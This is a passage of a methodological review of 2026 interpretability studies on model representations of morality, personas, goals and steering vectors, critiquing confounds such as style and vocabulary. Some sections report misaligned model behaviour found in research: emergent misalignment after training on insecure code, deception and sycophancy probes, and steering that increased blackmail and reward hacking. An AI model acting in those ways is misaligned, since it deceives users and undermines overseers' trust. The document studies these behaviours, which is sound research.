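Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average vector to remove any shared component. The 20 centred vectors add up to zero, so some of their cosines must be negative, and the average across pairs is about −0.05 if the vectors have similar lengths. A negative cosine alone is therefore not evidence that the model treats two values as opposed, and that evidence has to come from which pairs are most negative.

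### Matched twins for moral foundations

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses texts designed to prevent this kind of inflation. For each of the six foundations, it pairs 40 moral sentences with neutral twins of similar length, structure and topic. A separate linear probe for each foundation learned to distinguish the moral sentences from their own twins, and the probe's weights gave the foundation's direction. In the middle of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the mean cosine between the six directions was 0.26.

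To interpret this number, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral directions in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic:

| Directions | Neutral texts | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six moral foundations | Matched twins | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts | Matched twins | 0.013 |
| Six non-moral concepts | One shared pool | 0.53 |

The last row shows how much structure a shared pool of neutral texts can create. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average activations for two concepts and n the average for the pool, all measured from the overall average. If the three are unrelated and have length L, subtracting n from both concepts gives

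(a₁ − n) · (a₂ − n) = n · n = L²

Each difference has a squared length of 2L², so the cosine is 0.5, close to the measured 0.53. If each concept has its own neutral texts, the two subtracted averages differ and the expected cosine is zero. A study that compared six foundations with one neutral pool could therefore report a large shared "moral" component unrelated to morality.

The small dataset cannot explain the 0.26 either. Each direction comes from only 32 training pairs, but noise in separate sets of pairs makes directions look less related. Noise could still make the individual directions unreliable. Reblitz-Richardson calls a direction stable if versions from resampled pairs have a cosine above 0.8 with it. Resampling reuses the original pairs, so even a difference of means that was pure noise would reach a cosine of about 1/√2 = 0.71.

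The matched twins do not rule out two explanations besides morality. One is emotion, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson names this as the main open question and proposes a set of emotional but non-moral directions, again with matched twins. The other is that related concepts may have similar directions whether or not they are moral. Care and fairness are related, but tense, number and topic have no obvious relation to one another, so a near-zero cosine among those three is unsurprising. This makes the existing comparison set less closely matched than it appears. Six emotions would make a better comparison because they are both emotionally charged and related to one another.

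The other explanation is word meaning. At the first layer, where the network had done little to combine words, the mean cosine was already 0.22 and the probes were at least 94% accurate. The probes did no better than chance on the same model before training. An untrained network's activations still depend on which words occur, so this suggests that repeated word forms alone don't explain the probes' accuracy. Static word vectors might explain it, because they also capture meaning.

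An attempt to replicate the result on published moral vignettes gives weaker evidence because it used a shared neutral baseline, which would by itself produce cosines of about the size reported (means of 0.42 to 0.62). The two sets of texts gave directions for the same foundation with cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, so each direction was more similar to the directions for other foundations in its own set than to its counterpart in the other set.

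The foundations also did not form clusters. Reblitz-Richardson clustered OLMo-2 7B's activations for the moral sentences without using their labels, then compared the clusters with the foundations. The best layer scored 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Probes could recognise each foundation almost perfectly, but the distances between activations mostly reflected other differences between the sentences.

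### A test that could not succeed

Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the two groups that the theory predicts. The test statistic was the mean cosine within groups minus the mean cosine between groups. The permutation test recomputes it for every way of assigning the six foundations to two groups of three, and there are

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

such assignments. But placing care, fairness and liberty in the first group gives the same statistic as placing them in the second, because the same pairs stay together. The 20 assignments are therefore ten different splits, each counted twice. Even if the theory's split had the highest score of all, two of the 20 assignments would match it, for a p-value of 2/20 = 0.10. The test could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05 on any data. The actual p-values in OLMo-2 1B were 0.40 to 0.80.

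Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*) looked for the same groups in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built difference-of-means vectors from about 200 short scenarios per foundation, with breaches of social convention, written in the same format, as the contrast. They then tested the vectors on human-labelled Reddit posts. This guards against vectors that only capture the style of the scenarios, but not against vectors that capture vocabulary the scenarios and posts share.

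The vectors modestly separated the posts in all seven base models. The median AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. These figures come from the best layer among those where the vector pointed in the expected direction, so the chance level is probably above 0.50.

Yu and colleagues did not find the predicted groups either. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and sanctity was usually separate from the others. Loyalty and authority were barely separable in any model. The researchers had checked the scenarios for length and sentiment. Average lengths were similar, but loyalty and authority differed in sentiment more than any other pair (0.21 and −0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1). The vector between them may partly represent tone, which may not distinguish Reddit posts about loyalty from those about authority, so a confound can make two concepts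 look closer than they are.

Abootorabi and colleagues, by contrast, report support for the groups. They used a revised list with two foundations in one group and four in the other, and the mean cosine within groups exceeded the mean between groups by about 0.10 in both of their models. They give no p-value. There are only 15 ways to choose two foundations from six, so shuffling foundations between the groups cannot give a p-value below 0.067. For the five foundations that Yu and colleagues used, split two and three, the minimum is 0.10. None of the three studies could therefore have confirmed the grouping at the 0.05 level with this test. Eight foundations can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, which would allow a p-value of 0.029.

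### Confounded texts and conflated values

In all the studies above, two values may be close because the texts about them are alike or because the model itself does not separate them. Crossing the texts removes only the first cause.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used this approach for moral, grammatical and economic goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set kept the grammar intact and added a background object at one of four price levels, such as a cheap or an expensive watch. People's moral and grammatical ratings of the first set correlated at only 0.05, so the design separated moral from grammatical goodness.

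Many models did not keep the ratings apart. The table shows how a model's ratings of grammar and economic value correlated with the correct measure and with people's moral ratings:

| Model | Grammar: human grammar ratings | Grammar: human moral ratings | Economic value: price | Economic value: human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
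| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. Grammatical errors, by contrast, barely affected the moral ratings. Each action occurred at every error level, so the number of errors cannot explain the link between an action's morality and its grammar ratings. The conflation of morality with grammar seems to be in the models, although 17 actions are few and the sentences about them may differ in other ways.

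The economic result is less certain. The models rated the economic value of each sentence, which mentions both an action and an object, so a model could reasonably count the action. The benchmark was the object's retail price, and no people did the same rating task. Cho and colleagues report that sentiment, rarity and brand familiarity do not explain the link. When they reversed the moral component of the activations in Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between its economic ratings and price rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, which suggests that moral information had interfered with the ratings. Removing the component without reversing it did not give reliable results.

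Their geometric evidence is weaker than the ratings because only the test sentences were crossed. The vectors came from separate sets, and the good and bad actions used for the moral vector were not matched pairs. In Qwen2.5 7B, positions on the moral and grammatical vectors correlated at up to 0.75 across the crossed sentences. For the moral and economic vectors, the correlation was 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one. A single dimension of general goodness would not obviously produce a correlation that changes sign between layers.

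No study has yet crossed Schwartz's values with the subjects people argue about, so that every value is used to support the same set of conclusions. An argument for a smoking ban, for example, could appeal to personal safety, respect for rules or care for others. With this design, subject matter could not make neighbouring values look similar. The words used to express each value still could, and researchers could measure how much of Schwartz's circle those words can produce by using static word vectors for the same arguments.

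## Claims about personas and goals

Arguments for different values tend to be about different subjects, which can confound claims about how a model represents values. Research on personas has a similar problem because characters differ in how they write as well as in what they want. A pirate and a consultant who give the same advice will use different words, sentence lengths and layouts, and a model's activations reflect all of these.

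### How persona space is built

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and leviathans, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They worked in five steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five system prompts for each role. (A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation.)
2. The model under study answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role.
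3. A second model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it.
4. The researchers averaged the activations over all response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play. This gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.
5. They subtracted the mean of these vectors and ran principal component analysis (PCA).

The first component runs from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as the bard and the ghost, to roles that resemble an AI assistant, such as the evaluator and the reviewer. The roles' positions on this component correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models. Lu and colleagues then added the model's default persona, which they had left out of the PCA. It was only 3% of the roles' range from one end of the first component, but well inside the range on each of the next nine.

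They define the Assistant Axis itself as a difference of means:

axis = average default activation − average of the fully played role vectors

At the middle layer, the vector's cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in every model, so at least half of its squared length lies along that component. The rest could include anything specific to the default condition, such as the lack of an instruction to play a character.

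### What else separates a consultant from a ghost

Every role answered the same questions, so differences in question topic cannot have produced the axis. Length, formatting and vocabulary could still differ between roles, and the main analysis does not control for them. A consultant probably writes lists of recommendations, while a ghost probably writes atmospheric prose in the first person. Averaging over 1,200 responses removes random variation in wording but not consistent differences in style.

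The judging step adds another difference in vocabulary, because partly played responses mention being an AI, which fully played ones never do. Lu and colleagues observed that models usually kept their AI identity when they played roles close to the Assistant, such as a lawyer or a debugger. The first component may therefore partly reflect phrases such as "I am a language model".

Some of their other results also suggest that the axis partly reflects style. Steering far away from the Assistant end often made the models write in a mystical, theatrical style. In simulated conversations, a numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variance in where the model's reply fell on the axis. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept replies near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and requests for a particular authorial voice moved them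 away. The researchers interpret this movement as persona drift, but these requests also call for different kinds of writing, so replies would also move along a direction that tracked only register.

As one check, they ran the base version of Gemma, which Google has not trained as an assistant, on the responses that the trained version had written. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals. This suggests that the axes do not depend on assistant training, but the check does not control for style, because both versions processed the same texts, including any stylistic differences between the roles.

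Length does matter for at least one related direction. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) studies models that play a human user. Activation along a user-role direction correlated at 0.43 with how closely the model's style matched that of real users. Controlling for response length in tokens lowered the correlation to 0.31.

### The axis in other languages

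Translation is a partial test because it replaces nearly all the words. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, using 30 roles and 50 questions. The Spanish axis had a cosine of 0.911 with the English one. English and Spanish share few word forms, so repeated words cannot explain this similarity. Formatting and register still could, because bulleted lists look the same in both languages and a change of register also survives translation.

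The average cosine with English was 0.743, and the lowest was 0.378, for Swahili. Noise does not explain the low value. The cosine between two independent axes was 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so the ceiling for the cosine between the two languages is √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93. Dividing by this ceiling raises the Swahili figure only to 0.41.

The axes were less similar to the English axis in languages with less text on the web. This trend held when Yoo and colleagues controlled for how many tokens each language needs, and when they included responses that were not fully in role. The second check matters because only 38% of responses in the low-resource languages were fully in role, compared with 82% in the high-resource ones. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no native speakers checked them, so poorer translations could still contribute to the trend.

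The researchers also used a method that lists the words a direction makes a model more or less likely to produce. The Assistant end favoured nouns related to assistance, while the other end consisted mostly of Chinese literary terms. We would expect this if the axis combined a helpful role with a plain, unliterary register.

### Matrices that would test the axis

With one vector per role, 275 roles give an RDM of 37,675 distances. A variance partition would need at least these predictors:

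| Matrix | Distance between two roles |
|---|---|
| Role | Difference in people's ratings of how much each role resembles an AI assistant, based on its description alone |
| Length | Difference in average response length, with a second matrix for combined length |
| Layout | Difference in how often responses use lists, headings, bold type and line breaks |
| Register | Difference in sentence length, pronouns and function words |
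| Self-description | Difference in how often responses mention being an AI |
| Vocabulary | Distance between averaged static word vectors |

The unique share of the role matrix would measure how much resemblance to an assistant explains the geometry beyond what writing style explains. The raters should see only the persona descriptions, because ratings of the responses would also reflect their style. A small unique share would still be hard to interpret. Writing like a bard is part of being a bard, so controlling for style could remove some of the persona itself.

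A design that crossed role with style, as the 54 images crossed category with shape, would avoid this. Writers could put the answers of ten roles into each of ten styles, so that the ghost's advice also appears as a business memo and the consultant's as a ballad. A model that tracked only style could not then produce a false role effect.

### The same words from a different author

Another solution is to keep the text fixed and change only the description of its author. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. For instance, models trained on insecure code have praised dictators when asked unrelated questions. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely prevents this, so the code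 alone is not the cause. One explanation is that the training shifts the model towards the general persona of a reckless or malicious author.

Nadaf looked for this persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. The model first answered a question under a neutral prompt. It then processed that answer twice, once after a prompt describing its author as reckless and harmful, and once after one describing the author as cautious and helpful. Averaging the activations over the answer's tokens in each pass and subtracting one average from the other gave one difference vector per layer. The tokens were identical in both passes, so the answer's length, layout and vocabulary cancel out.

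Nadaf computed difference vectors for 12 pairs of prompts at 24 layers in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code). This gave 288 vectors per domain, and Nadaf kept their four main directions as that domain's persona subspace. Nadaf constructed style subspaces in the same way from prompts about register (formal or casual, terse or florid), and topic subspaces from prompts about subject matter.

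To compare two subspaces of k dimensions, let the columns of U and W be perpendicular unit vectors that span them. Then

overlap = ‖UᵀW‖² / k = (cos² θ₁ + … + cos² θₖ) / k

where the θs are the angles between the subspaces, dimension by dimension. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random subspaces it averages k divided by the number of coordinates, here 5,120. Nadaf also combined each contrast's four subspaces into a core of eight dimensions:

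| Comparison | Overlap | Random level |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, between domains | 0.513 | 0.0008 |
| Style, between domains | 0.801 | 0.0008 |
| Topic, between domains | 0.455 | 0.0008 |
| Persona core and style core | 0.182 | 0.0016 |
| Persona core and topic core | 0.097 | 0.0016 |

### Why the style result does not sink the persona result

Style subspaces were more alike across domains than persona subspaces were. Overlap between domains measures only how constant a contrast is, and the difference between formal and casual writing is much the same in medicine and in code. The result therefore doesn't show that style is the common structure and persona a by-product of it, since a style contrast and a persona contrast could each be identical in every domain and still be perpendicular to each other.

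The overlap between the persona's core and the style core was 0.182. It would be close to 1 if the persona were just a kind of style, because its core would then lie inside the style core. Before running the analysis, Nadaf decided to treat the persona as a separate structure only if this overlap was below 0.30 and the persona's overlap with itself across domains was more than twice as high. The second overlap was 2.8 times the first, so both conditions held.

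An overlap of 0.182 is also more than 100 times the random level. Across eight dimensions, that is about one and a half shared directions, compared with about a hundredth of one for random subspaces. The persona core therefore lies mostly outside the style core but has a clear stylistic part, which makes sense if the model represents reckless authors as writing somewhat differently.

The size of that part depends on how we weight the dimensions. The overlap counts all eight equally, but the difference vectors do not spread evenly over them. The spectra Nadaf reports imply that the main persona direction in each domain accounts for about 43 to 50% of the squared length of the difference vectors. Suppose the style core contained exactly that direction and nothing else from the persona core. The overlap would be only 1/8 = 0.125, well below the threshold, although style would account for nearly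 half of the persona contrast. We could settle this by measuring how much of the difference vectors lies in the style core.

The random level is also a lenient comparison, because real activations concentrate in relatively few directions, so any two contrasts may overlap more than random subspaces do. In another part of the study, Nadaf compared how training had shifted the activations of three misaligned models, which had learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and texts on extreme sports. After Nadaf removed a common component, the similarity of the shifts was 0.90. The theoretical chance level was 0.014, but randomly generated changes to the model, processed in the same way, scored 0.11. The similarity of 0.90 is still far above this stricter baseline. A comparable baseline for the style test might show that some of the 0.182 is not specific to style.

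Even with the answer fixed, the words of the prompt can affect the answer's activations through attention. All the persona prompts use the same carrier sentence and contrast recklessness with caution, so some of the overlap of 0.513 between domains could come from repeated vocabulary. Describing the author in different words in each domain, or through past actions instead of adjectives, would test this.

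The persona subspace also overlaps the Assistant direction, with an average cosine of 0.565, so the two lines of research may partly concern the same structure. Interventions suggest that the subspace affects behaviour, but all this evidence comes from one 14-billion-parameter model.

### Persona clusters for deception

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built a smaller persona space for deception in Llama 3.2 3B. They used eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, and a default assistant. The first principal component completely separated the deceptive roles from the honest ones. This is unlikely to be chance, because only two of the 6,435 ways to label seven of the 15 roles honest would give a perfect split. But the model wrote a different set of answers for each role, so the component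 could reflect the different words used in evasive and open answers.

Better evidence comes from ten datasets that other researchers created. Probes that used only the first three persona components mostly transferred between these datasets better than probes that used the full activations. The study also compared the persona components with random subspaces and with components from the datasets themselves, which tests whether any reduction in dimensions would help as much.

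The datasets for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well only between datasets in the same cluster. Three of the five datasets come from the same benchmark, so their common source might explain part of the clustering. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such clusters are distinct personas in the model or artefacts of how they built the axis.

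Some persona spaces include style by design. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), the third component runs between a persona defined by emoji and one defined by capital letters.

### Traits depend on who has them

Researchers usually extract the vector for a trait such as assertiveness while the model acts as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* repeats the extraction while the model plays other personas and finds that the trait's vector changes. The changes were consistent across traits and personas and coincided with differences in how well probes and steering worked.

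A probe calibrated on the default assistant may therefore fail when the model is in character, whatever the cause. It is harder to establish whether the trait itself is represented differently. An assertive pirate and an assertive lawyer use different words to be assertive, and subtracting each persona's unassertive version from its assertive one cancels only the vocabulary those two versions share. The comparison also needs a noise ceiling from repeated extractions under a single persona, like the repeated English runs in the study of languages.

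*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares the whole pattern of similarities among 385 trait directions in Qwen 2.5 7B with people's views of which traits go together. The two similarity matrices correlated at 0.76 at the best layer. The directions had an average cosine of 0.003, so a large shared component did not inflate the match.

Static vectors for the trait words could produce part of this match. Partialling out the distances between those vectors would show what the model adds. The prompts behind this result combined a character with a trait. Prompts that gave only a character would be a cleaner starting point, provided they did not contain the trait's name or its synonyms.

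### Goals: mostly decoding

Evidence that goals form clusters is limited. Three prominent studies from 2026 examine how models represent goals or progress towards them, but none compares an RDM of many goals with a theory of how those goals relate.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, come closest. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct programming tasks with two to four steps, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, then counting something else. They looked for the next step in the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To select heads, they transferred head outputs from a task in one programming language to a different task in another, and kept the 122 heads whose outputs best made the model begin the first task in the second language.

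For their main result, they decoded what these heads wrote at one token by adding it up and inserting the sum into a separate run of the model, which then described the operation in words. At the end of the previous line of code, the description matched the upcoming step about 60% of the time. At the indentation, three tokens before the code for the step began, it matched at least 90% of the time. The prompt already lists the steps in plain language, so the model did not have to invent the goal. The decoding shows that these heads carry the listed step that the model is about to write in code.

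For the geometric result, the researchers compared the heads' combined output just before a step began with their output at later points. Cosine similarity was higher for the same step in a different program and programming language than for a different step in the same program. The gap narrowed as the model finished the step.

This comparison works like a crossed design, because a model that tracked only the surrounding code would have produced the opposite result. But it does not vary the goal independently of the instruction's wording. Two requests to check for palindromes probably both contain the word "palindrome", and Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model keeps rereading the instruction as it works, so the similarity could come from the instruction's vocabulary. The choice of heads may also contribute to the similarity, because the selection favoured heads whose outputs work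 across languages. Describing one goal in several ways, for example as finding words that read the same backwards, would help separate the goal from its description.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans for several moves ahead. After the model reasoned in writing, its activations held less information about the map and more about the next move.

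This is also decoding, and the text-only baseline is unusually high because the prompt contains the grid with one token per square, so a simple program could find the goal without error. A successful probe therefore shows that the model keeps the goal's location available, but not that it represents the location as something to pursue. A useful control would be a square that looks like a goal but isn't one.

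The behavioural tests include something similar. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. Running the probes on these grids could show whether the activations treat the key as a goal. The agent's performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated, reflected or transposed the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. This is a good control for positional preferences in the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't cover the probes.

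### The value axis

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks value in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed.

The researchers used 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 as feedback. Once the assistant has discovered the criterion, its rewrites meet it on the first attempt. For the first paragraph after the discovery, the researchers subtracted the average activation before the decisive token from the average after it. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the decisive token is the dash.

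The resulting direction separated the two parts of such paragraphs with an AUC above 0.95, even for criteria it was not built from. Position confounds this test. The tokens after the criterion always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked only position would also generalise to new criteria. One could remove the confound by placing the same paragraph after two different histories, one in which dashes had earned +1 and another in which the past tense had. The paragraph's words and their positions would be identical, and only the expected success would differ.

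Position is a less plausible explanation for the axis's behaviour on other tasks. After the model had solved a mathematics problem, Jiang and colleagues asked it whether its answer was correct. Activations scored higher on the axis for "yes" than for "no". When the researchers asked whether the answer was incorrect, "no" scored higher, so the axis does not simply respond to the word "yes". Solutions in which the model changed course also scored lower than those in which it did not, even when the researchers compared sections at the same distance from the start.

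The results on code are more ambiguous. Correct solutions scored higher than corrupted ones, but shuffling the lines or replacing variable names with single letters produced clearer differences than introducing bugs or syntax errors. Single-letter names make a program harder to read but don't break it, so a pure estimate of success should change more in response to a bug. The axis may partly reflect how unusual the text is for the model.

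Another experiment rules out a simple effect of vocabulary. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model, each to prefer a particular word, then measured the axis on ordinary sentences containing that word. Scores on the preferred word rose about 25 times as much as scores on control words. The sentences were the same before and after training, so the change must have come from the model. But the training also made the preferred word more likely as an answer, so the rise could reflect either expected success or familiarity.

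## What steering experiments add

When confounds make it uncertain what a direction represents, researchers can often point to a steering experiment in which adding the vector to a model's activations changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. They infer that the model must use the direction. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that something in the vector affects behaviour. But a vector can mix several things, and the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the change.

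### Adding a vector, step by step

Steering starts with a vector for a concept, usually a difference of means. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built one for each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty about one's limits and overclaiming. They scale the vector to length one, which gives v̂, and multiply it by a strength α and by n̄, the average length of an activation at that layer. They then add the result to the activation h at every position of the model's reply:

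h′ = h + α × n̄ × v̂

At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. The later layers process h′ like any other activation. Subtracting the vector pushes the model towards the opposite concept. Another model scored how well the replies expressed the concept and fitted the prompt, and how fluent they were. At the best settings, the combined score averaged 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2 in three models, so steering often works.

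The steering results most relevant to safety concern misaligned behaviour. According to Choi and Weber's *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding their "desperate" vector to Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased blackmail and reward hacking (getting credit for a task without really doing it), while adding the "calm" vector reduced both. These opposite effects make it unlikely that steering merely disrupted the model. The result is also more informative than a change of tone, because neither behaviour consists of emotional language. However, the "desperate" vector might make the model more likely to write a phrase such as "no other option", and the model might then act consistently with what it wrote.

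### Behaviour can change through vocabulary

As *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns, a steering vector may capture surface differences between the two sets of prompts behind it. Suppose that a vector v is the sum of a concept part c and a lexical part l. Each word in the model's vocabulary has an output vector u, and the model scores the word by multiplying u with the final activation. If the later layers passed the addition on unchanged, adding α × v would change the word's score by

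α × u·v = α × u·c + α × u·l

The lexical term can raise the scores of words typical of the concept even if the concept term is zero. Raising a word's score by 2 multiplies its odds by about 7.4 relative to words whose scores stay the same.

Choi and Weber asked Llama 3 70B to write one sentence while they steered it towards joy or anger. Three raters who did not know the conditions scored the tone at 7.3 out of 10 with joy steering and 1.1 with anger steering. But the angry sentences scored only 2.4 out of 10 for coherence, and about 40% of their recognisable words were expletives. A vector that represented only swearing could have produced much the same tone ratings.

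Vocabulary may also explain effects on behaviour that seems unrelated to the concept. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found that steering Llama 3.1 8B along an arousal axis changed how often it refused requests, while random directions had almost no effect. Their explanation is that refusals rely on typical words such as "can't", and that the axis changes the scores of these words. To test this, they froze the scores of 21 words typical of refusing or complying at their values from the start of the reply:

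| Refusal rate | No steering | Steering towards low arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal generation | 86.5% | 90.0% |
| 21 random words frozen | 86.5% | 90.0% |
| 21 typical words frozen | 26.0% | 44.0% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that freezing the words makes the steering effect collapse. The refusal rate did collapse, but the gap between the steered and unsteered model grew from 3.5 to 18 points. The frozen scores may already have reflected the steering, which could explain the gap. The experiment therefore shows that refusal depends on these words, but it doesn't show that steering works only through them.

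### Different vectors can have the same effect

In February 2026, Venkatesh and Kurapath, in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argued that behaviour cannot reveal which vector represents a concept. For a small addition, the change in the model's output scores is approximately α × Jv, where the matrix J describes how strongly each score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If J has a null direction n, meaning that Jn = 0, then

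J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

Adding any multiple of n to v therefore leaves the output unchanged, and infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

The proof is correct for one prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt, and a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. An exact null direction may not exist, because models have far more words in their vocabulary than coordinates in an activation. The argument therefore depends on whether many directions have almost no effect in practice.

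Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. They also compared each difference-of-means vector with a principal component from the same prompts. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the resulting trait scores differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. These figures compare one steered model with another, so two vectors that both had very little effect would also appear equivalent.

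The random additions did change the output. Steering Qwen for truthfulness moved its scores for the next word by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by another 118. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one caused a larger shift. In Qwen, the shift from adding a vector was 0.67 to 0.73 times the shift from replacing one. By Pythagoras' theorem, this ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, if every direction had an equally strong effect, because replacing a vector both removes one effect and adds another.

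This evidence does not establish strict non-identifiability, but it is still a problem for using steering results to answer a charge of confounding. Steering studies usually measure a trait score or how often a behaviour occurs, and quite different vectors can produce similar values of either.

### Causal directions with uninformative distances

Even if every vector in a study steers the model as intended, the distances between the vectors may mean nothing. Let a and b be perpendicular vectors of length one that steer a model towards honesty and power, and let n be a third perpendicular vector that doesn't affect the measured behaviour. The vectors a + 2n and b + 2n would steer just as well as a and b, but their cosine would be

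(2 × 2) / (1 + 2²) = 0.8

A researcher could confirm the honesty and power vectors by steering and then report that the model represents the two concepts as similar, even though all of the similarity comes from a shared component, n. A shared baseline could introduce such a component.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that ranking attention heads by causal effect and by geometry put different heads at the top. They gave four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters examples of seven relations, such as antonyms, in three formats: English questions, questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. They ranked each model's heads by how much a head's output helped the model find the right answer when inserted into a prompt with scrambled examples. They also used RSA to rank the heads by how well their outputs grouped the prompts by relation regardless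 of format. In each model, the top ten heads from the two rankings had at most one in common.

The summed outputs of the causal heads clustered by format, and vectors for the same relation from different formats were nearly at right angles. The summed outputs of the RSA heads clustered mainly by relation, as we would expect from how the researchers chose them. Steering provided a separate test. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty":

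| Source of the antonym vector | Causal heads | RSA heads |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet" up 56 points | "sweet" up 49 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket up 53 points | "sweet" up 35 points |

The causal vector from multiple-choice prompts also encoded the prompt format. The RSA vectors transferred better between formats, but they usually had smaller effects and did little when the prompt did not already contain the relation. The vectors with the strongest effect on behaviour therefore did not have the most meaningful geometry.

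Steering can also produce correct answers without a human-like similarity structure. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, asked people and two Gemma 2 models which of two round objects was more like a third, either in size or in kind. They used each set of answers to build a two-dimensional map of 46 objects and compared the models' maps with people's. In the 27-billion-parameter model, difference-of-means steering and a method called task vectors were about equally accurate, but the match with people's maps was 0.44 for difference-of-means steering and 0.10 for task vectors, where 1 is a perfect match.

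Prompting made the models' size judgements fairly accurate, but their maps were still a poor match for people's. Studdiford and colleagues suggest that people cannot fully ignore an object's kind when they judge its size, while a model can. The models' maps come from their answers rather than their activations, so they do not test the internal geometry directly.

### Changing one quantity

Sofroniew and colleagues' graded scenarios avoid some of these problems by changing one quantity in the text, instead of the activations, and measuring how the emotion vectors respond. To see why this is a hard test for averaged word vectors, consider four invented sentences:

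- The climbers have gone 2 days without water.
- The climbers have gone 9 days without water.
- The climbers have enough water for 2 days.
- The climbers have enough water for 9 days.

Each sentence has eight words. Changing 2 to 9 changes the averaged vector by one-eighth of the difference between the vectors for "9" and "2", whatever the other words are. If f is a fear direction, the score changes by

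f · (vector for "9" − vector for "2") / 8

in both pairs. A model that represents the danger should score higher on fear when the climbers go longer without water and lower when they have more of it. Averaged word vectors cannot produce these opposite changes.

A study that includes only the first pair still has a numeric confound, because the fear direction might respond to larger numbers or to particular digits. Marjieh and colleagues showed that activations carry information about both. Hollowell's vectors also peaked on bare numerals for 36 of the 171 emotions, although many of these numerals belonged to the markers that replace people's names. Using both pairs would separate number from danger. Changing the unit would be another check, since "2 days" and "48 hours" describe the same danger with different digits.

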